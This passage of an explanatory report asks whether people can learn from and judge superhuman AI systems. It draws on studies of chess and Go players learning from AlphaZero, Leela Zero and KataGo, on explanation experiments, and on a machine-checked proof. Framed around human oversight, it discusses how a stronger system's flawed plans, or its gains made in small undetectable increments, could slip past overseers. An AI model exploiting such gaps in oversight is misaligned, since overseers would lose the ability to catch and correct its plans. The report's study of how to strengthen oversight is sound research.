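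Hewitt and colleagues, whose paper shares a co-author with the chess study, are less cautious and cite the concepts as successfully taught and "alien, but learnable". The evidence is only encouraging. The players probably got better at predicting AlphaZero's moves in this kind of position, but it is unclear whether the particular concepts contributed much to the improvement.

No replication seems to have been published. AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, and the researchers withheld individual answers for privacy. But they published all the puzzles used in the experiment, so another team could give them to strong players, with a proper control group, without needing AlphaZero.

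### Putting engine moves into words

More recent work starts instead with explanations that people can read. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, used language models to explain why Stockfish, currently the strongest chess engine, prefers one move to another. Their method, BinProp, does not use the engine's internal activity.

A language model proposes a motif, a feature that a position either has or lacks, and writes it as a short computer program. The researchers run the program on 100,000 winning positions and 100,000 losing ones. Being ahead in material, for example, holds in 61.5 per cent of the winning positions and 5.5 per cent of the losing ones. They keep a motif if it is more common in winning positions by over one percentage point and doesn't overlap too much with a better one. The model makes 100 attempts. To explain a move, BinProp picks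 the motifs that tend to appear after that move but not after the alternative, and a language model puts them into words.

Press and Golubev tested each motif on 24 positions not used to choose it. Eight came after the better move, eight came after the weaker one, and eight came from lines that began like the good ones but included a later mistake that lost the advantage. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups, which helps catch explanations that describe an accidental detail of the board.

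When the researchers simply asked language models for motifs, the models did badly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1 per cent, partly because it relied on details such as which square a queen stood on. With BinProp it averaged 29.6 per cent, the best result of the eight models tested, but tossing a coin for every position would average about 35 per cent on this measure. The comparison is a little unfair, because a motif tends to produce the same result for similar boards and so fails on a whole group at once. Still, the motifs were clearly poor at distinguishing a good position from a similar one where the advantage had gone.

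Fifteen titled players also compared BinProp's explanations with those the models gave when asked directly. They picked BinProp's in 59.9 per cent of 232 choices, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48.5 to 70.9, so they may have had no preference. Nobody tested whether reading the explanations improved anyone's chess.

Club players already know many of BinProp's motifs, such as having two bishops against one. Press and Golubev say they measure how well an idea separates good positions from bad ones, not whether the engine uses that idea. Their explanations are therefore readable but may have little to do with how the engine chose its move. AlphaZero's concept vectors come from the program itself, but they have no reliable description in words. Nobody has yet taken a concept from inside a chess program, stated it in words, and shown that players who read the statement do better than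 players who study the same examples without it.

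## Whether people can learn enough to judge a stronger system's plans

A grandmaster who has learned one of AlphaZero's concepts may find more of its moves, but an overseer has to look at a plan the system proposes and decide whether it should go ahead. People can learn several things from a stronger system, and studies don't always separate them:

- Copying: the person repeats a choice the system made in the same situation. A Go player might memorise a program's reply to a common corner position.
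- Applying: the person uses the idea behind the choice in a situation they haven't seen before.
- Judging: the person can tell the system's good plans from its bad ones, including bad ones that look good.

Overseeing a system requires judging its plans. Someone who learns to copy the system perfectly will also copy its mistakes. Learning to apply the system's ideas helps more, because an overseer who would have chosen a different plan has a reason to question the system's. But if the system is stronger, the overseer's plan will usually be worse.

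An ordinary accuracy score can hide the difference. Suppose a system produces 100 plans, of which five are bad, and two people review them.

| | Bad plans stopped | Good plans stopped | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 5 | 0 of 95 | 95 |
| Examines each plan | 4 of 5 | 10 of 95 | 89 |

The first person scores higher but provides no oversight. To measure how well people judge plans, researchers have to include plans they know are bad and count how many of them people stop. The grandmaster study measured how well players could apply what they had learned, since Schut and colleagues asked them to find AlphaZero's move in new positions, not to identify its mistakes.

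### Michie's ultra-strong criterion

In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed grading machine-learning systems partly by what people can learn from them. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) describes his three grades. A weak system gets better with more data but explains nothing. A strong system also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can read, such as rules. An ultra-strong system gives explanations that measurably improve people's performance on new cases, beyond what they achieve by learning on their own.

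To test this, researchers give one group examples to study and a similar group the machine's explanation. Both groups then work on new cases without the material.

effect of the explanation = average score with the explanation − average score from examples alone

If the averages are 78 and 70, the effect is 8 points, and the researchers still have to check that it isn't due to chance. The effect can be negative if the explanation confuses people. Michie's criterion is stricter than asking whether people improved, because people often improve just by practising. But it only requires people to apply what they learned, since a person could pass without having to reject a bad answer.

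Stephen Muggleton and colleagues reported the first demonstration in 2018, on a task of learning relations between things. They used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces short logical rules, and the explanations people read were the rules themselves. In later studies, Muggleton's group wrote explanations by hand from the rules a system had learned. Some people learned a winning strategy for a simple game from these explanations, and others used them to rediscover merge sort, a standard way for a computer to sort a list.

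In these studies, people did worse with an explanation than without one when understanding it took more effort than solving the problem.

### When language models wrote the explanations

Writing explanations by hand requires an expert for every new subject, so Ai, Muggleton and colleagues had language models write them instead. They tested these explanations on a simplified version of the Air Force technicians' work. A circuit of batteries, gates and lightbulbs has one faulty gate, and supplying power at a test point narrows down where the fault is. The learner must choose the best first test.

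The best test divides the possible faults most evenly. With eight suspect gates, a test that splits them four and four provides one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no result can give. A test that splits them one and seven provides only 0.54 bits. Ai and colleagues scored each answer by the information it would provide, scaled so that the best test available in each problem scored 1.

The researchers recruited 150 people online and analysed results from 144. Everyone took three short lessons on circuits and saw whether their answers were right. Of these, 40 received no explanations, 62 received explanations from the language models, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. Participants then attempted 15 new problems: five on circuits, five on finding a blockage in water pipes and five on finding a number in an ordered list. Halving the possibilities works for all of them,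 so the pipe and list problems tested whether people could apply the idea beyond circuits.

The groups did not differ significantly on the circuits (p = 0.32), the pipes (p = 0.85) or the lists (p = 0.41). Yet language models used as judges had rated this kind of explanation above the handwritten ones from Muggleton's earlier studies, so such ratings are evidently a poor substitute for testing readers.

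The experts' explanations also made no significant difference overall, although the paper's title attributes the failure to the language models. They helped only in a later, exploratory analysis of the 56 people who had done well on their first problem. Those with expert explanations did much better on circuits than those with none (d = 1.08) or those with the models' explanations (d = 0.97). Ai and colleagues suggest that the experts' explanations worked because they were short and stuck to the main rule. That fits the earlier studies, but 56 people is a small sample to divide among three groups, and researchers who look at enough subgroups will usually find a difference by chance.

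The models were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones might write shorter and better explanations. The explanations may also have had little to add because many people already know the halving trick from guessing games, and the rest could have worked it out from the feedback. People may still be able to learn from a model's explanations, but the study gives no reason to assume that they will.

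### What Go players learned from programs

Professional Go players have been learning from much stronger programs for almost ten years. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no person has reached an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. The Elo scale predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. Taken literally, this gap means that the best human player would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

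Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 1.3 million moves that Korean Go professionals played between 2014 and 2020. For each move, they used the program Leela Zero to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have played. If the estimates were 48 and 52 per cent, the player's move was four percentage points worse. On average, the professionals' moves were 3.52 points worse than the program's.

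After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, professional Go players could study its moves, but their own play barely changed. Their play improved markedly after Leela Zero became freely available in October 2017. Players could then see the program's estimate of who was winning, the moves it had considered and the continuation it predicted. Shin and colleagues conclude that people learned from the program's reasoning as well as its moves.

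They also used South Korea's compulsory military service as a natural experiment, because players in the army had no access to the programs. Only players with access improved after the release of Leela Zero. This is good evidence against the idea that everyone was getting better anyway, although players in the army probably also practised less overall.

The timing is weaker evidence that players improved because they could see the reasoning. AlphaGo's published games were a fixed collection, while players could use Leela Zero to analyze any position as often as they liked, including positions from a game they had played the night before. A discussion on the writer Henrik Karlsson's blog suggests that the open programs may have helped by letting players absorb a huge number of examples, which would fit the timing equally well.

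The study also used Leela Zero both to teach the players and to test them. A player who had only memorised its moves would have scored well, so the scores don't separate copying from applying what was taught.

### Principles or memorised moves

Some of the improvement was certainly memorisation. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined the first eight alternating moves in a corner across nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. Before 2017, the four most popular patterns made up about 8 to 13 per cent of those played. Afterwards the share of the top four rose to as much as 37 per cent. The pattern that became most popular had hardly ever appeared before 2017, but it soon accounted for 18.7 per cent.

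The best players converged the most. In 2021 the ten most popular patterns made up 66.8 per cent of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 per cent of those played by the bottom tenth. The programs give no reasons for their suggestions, and Choi and colleagues think the top players were better at understanding them. But the figures measure only how often people played the patterns, so the top players may just have copied more diligently. Players also spent less time on these opening patterns than before and more on later moves, as one would expect if they had prepared the openings at home.

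A 2023 study by Shin and others found that professionals were also playing more novel moves, and that novelty was associated with better decisions. This is compatible with the convergence Choi and colleagues found, because players can all switch from the old moves to the same new ones.

Even a high rate of agreement with a program doesn't prove that people copied it. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a replay of 300 years of Go games, in which human players agreed more and more often over time with a program like AlphaGo Zero. Agreement began to rise steeply in 2017, but part of the increase came before anyone had a program to copy.

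Shin and colleagues found improvement up to each player's 50th move, which suggests that players learned something more general than corner patterns. An eight-move corner pattern includes four moves by each player, so four patterns would account for only 16 of those 50. By a player's 50th move there are about 100 stones on the board, and few games still match one that the player has studied. After that move, the professionals played no better than they used to. Shin and colleagues suggest that later positions are too complex and vary too much from game to game. The players therefore seem to have learned some principles for the opening, but not a better understanding of Go that they could use throughout a game.

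A match in July 2026 included examples of both kinds of learning. Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, played three games against KataGo, a free program, with a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points. His moves agree with AI suggestions 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 28.5 per cent, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). He lost the first game, in which KataGo's opening move was so unusual that, he said, everything he had prepared was useless almost immediately.

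The Go teacher Nate Morse discusses the other two games in an interview with Lantz in *go lives*. In the second, KataGo started a very complicated corner fight, but Shin Jinseo had memorised the whole sequence, partly from studying KataGo. In the third, Shin gave up a little of his lead at a time to keep the game simple, and won by 11.5 points. He could not have learned when to do that by memorising sequences. Morse says AI has made professional openings depend less on exact sequences and more on principles, such as knowing when the rest of the board makes it right to abandon a pattern halfway, though he says he doesn't know much about how the top professionals use the programs.

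Researchers could test this more directly by starting games from unfamiliar positions. Lomasov and colleagues tested a chess network this way, using 240 positions from a form of chess in which the back-row pieces start in a random order. Without the usual openings, their methods were 10 to 20 per cent worse at detecting human concepts inside the network, which suggests that some of what had looked like a concept was a memorised pattern. Researchers could give professional Go players a similar test, using positions that no opening book covers.

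Learning from a stronger program also has diminishing returns. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players and found that the newest neural-network programs had not significantly improved the best players' moves. Chess players had been studying with programs stronger than themselves since the early 2000s, so they may have had less left to learn than Go players did in 2017.

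### Catching a stronger player's mistakes

None of these studies of games tested whether people could judge a stronger system's moves, but there are some examples of people doing so. When Shin Jinseo comments on his championship games, he sometimes says he believes a move that KataGo recommends is an error. Morse thinks such errors exist and aren't especially hard to find for someone who knows what to look for. Researchers also found that KataGo misjudged certain positions in which one group of stones surrounds another, and people could easily understand the mistake once they had seen it. KataGo's developers then trained it on those positions.

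People can catch a much stronger system making mistakes, at least when they can follow the moves to the end and see who captures what. Morse thinks Shin Jinseo was better than KataGo at this sort of calculation during the match. It is harder to tell, once the calculation ends, which of two quite different positions wins by about eight points and which by about seven. Morse says no person can judge all the details correctly, and he considers this the main difference between people and programs.

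KataGo usually beats people by gaining a fraction of a point at a time over many moves. An overseer with Shin Jinseo's ability might notice a plan that loses a group of stones, but probably not one that loses a fifth of a point 40 times.

Copying a stronger system can make an overseer worse at judging its plans by making them too confident. Morse says that weaker players have become far too sure that a move is right when it matches KataGo's choice. He learns more by predicting the program's output and then checking. When he expects a gain of half a point and KataGo shows a loss of three, he knows that his theory is wrong and can try to find out why.

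### Explanations with and without feedback

Morse's way of studying depends on finding out whether he was right, and research outside games suggests that such feedback matters a good deal. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 74 studies in which people used an AI system's output to do tasks such as classifying images or predicting house prices. It compared how well the person and the system did together with how well the better of the two did alone, so a positive effect size means that the combination did better.

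| Conditions | Results | Effect size (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, and people learned the right answer after each case | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations, but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

This comparison comes closer to measuring how well a person judges the system's answers. Suppose the system is right in 80 cases out of 100 and the person alone is right in 70. A person who accepts every answer will also get 80, which counts as zero improvement over the system. To reach 85, the person has to correct at least five of the system's mistakes, and more if they also overrule some of its right answers.

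Without feedback, people who saw explanations did worse than the person or the system alone, whichever was stronger. One likely reason is that a plausible explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong answer as easily as a right one, and without feedback they never find out. With feedback, the estimate is positive, but its interval includes zero, so it doesn't establish that explanations plus feedback improve results. The estimated difference between the two conditions, 0.60, is better supported, though its interval starts at zero.

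Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none of them varied it within the experiment. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the result is correlational. The tasks with feedback may have been easier or had better explanations. The original review of these studies also found that when the system was stronger than the person, the two together tended to do worse than the system alone. An overseer of a superhuman system would always be in that situation.

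### Proofs that a computer has checked

In mathematics, people can accept a result from a stronger system before they understand it. A proof checker is a program that confirms that every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the ones before. If the proof passes, people only have to check that the statement it proves means what they think it means, and that statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

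In early November 2026, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. The result means that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question about data with exponentially fewer reads of that data than an ordinary computer needs. The proof checker Lean certified the proof. Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, reported that month in "Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!" that human experts had also gone through the proof and understood it.

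This case is encouraging because experts took only weeks to understand a proof that people had failed to find for years. But they had the unusual advantage of already knowing that the proof was correct, so if a step made no sense to them, they could be sure they had misunderstood it. The proof was also written out in full, in concepts that a mathematician could look up or build from a definition. AlphaZero's reasons for a queen move are not written down, nor are they expressed in concepts that people can look up or build from definitions.

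Mathematicians also want more than correctness. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, signed a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that the companies' race to solve famous problems is harming the field. The checker is enough for someone who only has to decide whether to accept a theorem, but a mathematician who wants to use the idea in another problem, or to decide which problem to try next, has to understand the proof.

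### Plans with no checker

No program can check most plans the way Lean checks a mathematical proof. For example, no program can confirm that a proposed hospital reorganisation will save lives, because the outcome depends on facts that nobody has completely written down.

Experiments can help people judge a plan they don't fully understand. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, points out that mathematicians establish claims by proof and scientists by physical experiment, and that nature doesn't try to deceive the experimenter. An overseer who doesn't understand why a drug should work can still run a trial, and the hospital could try its new arrangement on one ward first. This works if the trial is cheap, the result comes quickly and the plan is reversible. It fails for plans that take 20 years to show results or can't be undone, which are the plans where an overseer's judgment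 matters most.

Overseers get the least useful practice at judging long-term plans, because someone who rejects a 20-year plan never finds out whether it would have worked.

One way around this could be to train overseers on plans with known faults, much as one expert in PARI sets a fault for another to find. Researchers would take plans that had turned out well, insert a flaw into some of them, and ask people to approve or reject each one, with feedback. A second set, with different kinds of flaw, would test whether people had learned to judge plans or only to recognise the flaws they had practised on. If people who had first studied the system's concepts rejected more of the flawed plans than people who had done only the same practice, that would be evidence that the concepts help with oversight. However, the flaws would be limited to ones that a person or another AI system had already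 thought of.

### Whether people could learn any concept in steps

The optimistic view is that people can learn even very advanced concepts if someone breaks them into small enough pieces. Most of what a mathematics student knows by age 20 would have baffled the best mathematicians of ancient Greece, yet the student learned it through a sequence of lessons. People also learned a lot in 25 hours from Sherlock's well-chosen series of cases.

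Go also provides some support for this view. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, quote David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, describing its famous 37th move. Players had learned from childhood to make that kind of move only on the third or fourth line from the edge, and AlphaGo made it on the fifth. AlphaGo had estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a person would choose the move. Silver says it is now part of Go knowledge. He also describes how AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the traditional corner patterns during training and then replaced some of them with its own. Its ideas grew out of many small discoveries, and a teacher might be able to take people through a similar sequence.

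Players can adopt a move without grasping the general pattern behind it, and Hewitt and colleagues say that nobody yet understands that pattern. Learners may also have no convenient place to start. In the chess network that Lomasov and colleagues studied, human concepts fitted the early layers fairly well and the deeper ones poorly. The deeper layers may use concepts that a person could learn but hasn't met, or they may combine hundreds of small considerations that no person could weigh at once. Morse describes KataGo's judgment in the second way, as a mixture of several hundred kinds of information, most of them obscure to people.

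On the pessimistic view, some concepts would take more memory or time to learn than a person has, however good the teaching. Teaching in steps helps with memory, because practice joins small rules into larger ones and frees attention for the next step. The time limit is harder to overcome. A person who checked one step a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 83 years to check a justification with ten million steps. A summary would be quicker to read, but the overseer would have to trust that it was accurate.

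Many people can check a long proof by dividing it up, because if every step follows from the ones before it, the whole proof is correct, even if nobody has read all of it. This doesn't work for a plan, because parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together, as two medicines can be. Reviewers could be right about each part and still miss the danger. Someone has to understand how the parts affect one another, and for a large enough plan that may be more than one person can keep in mind.
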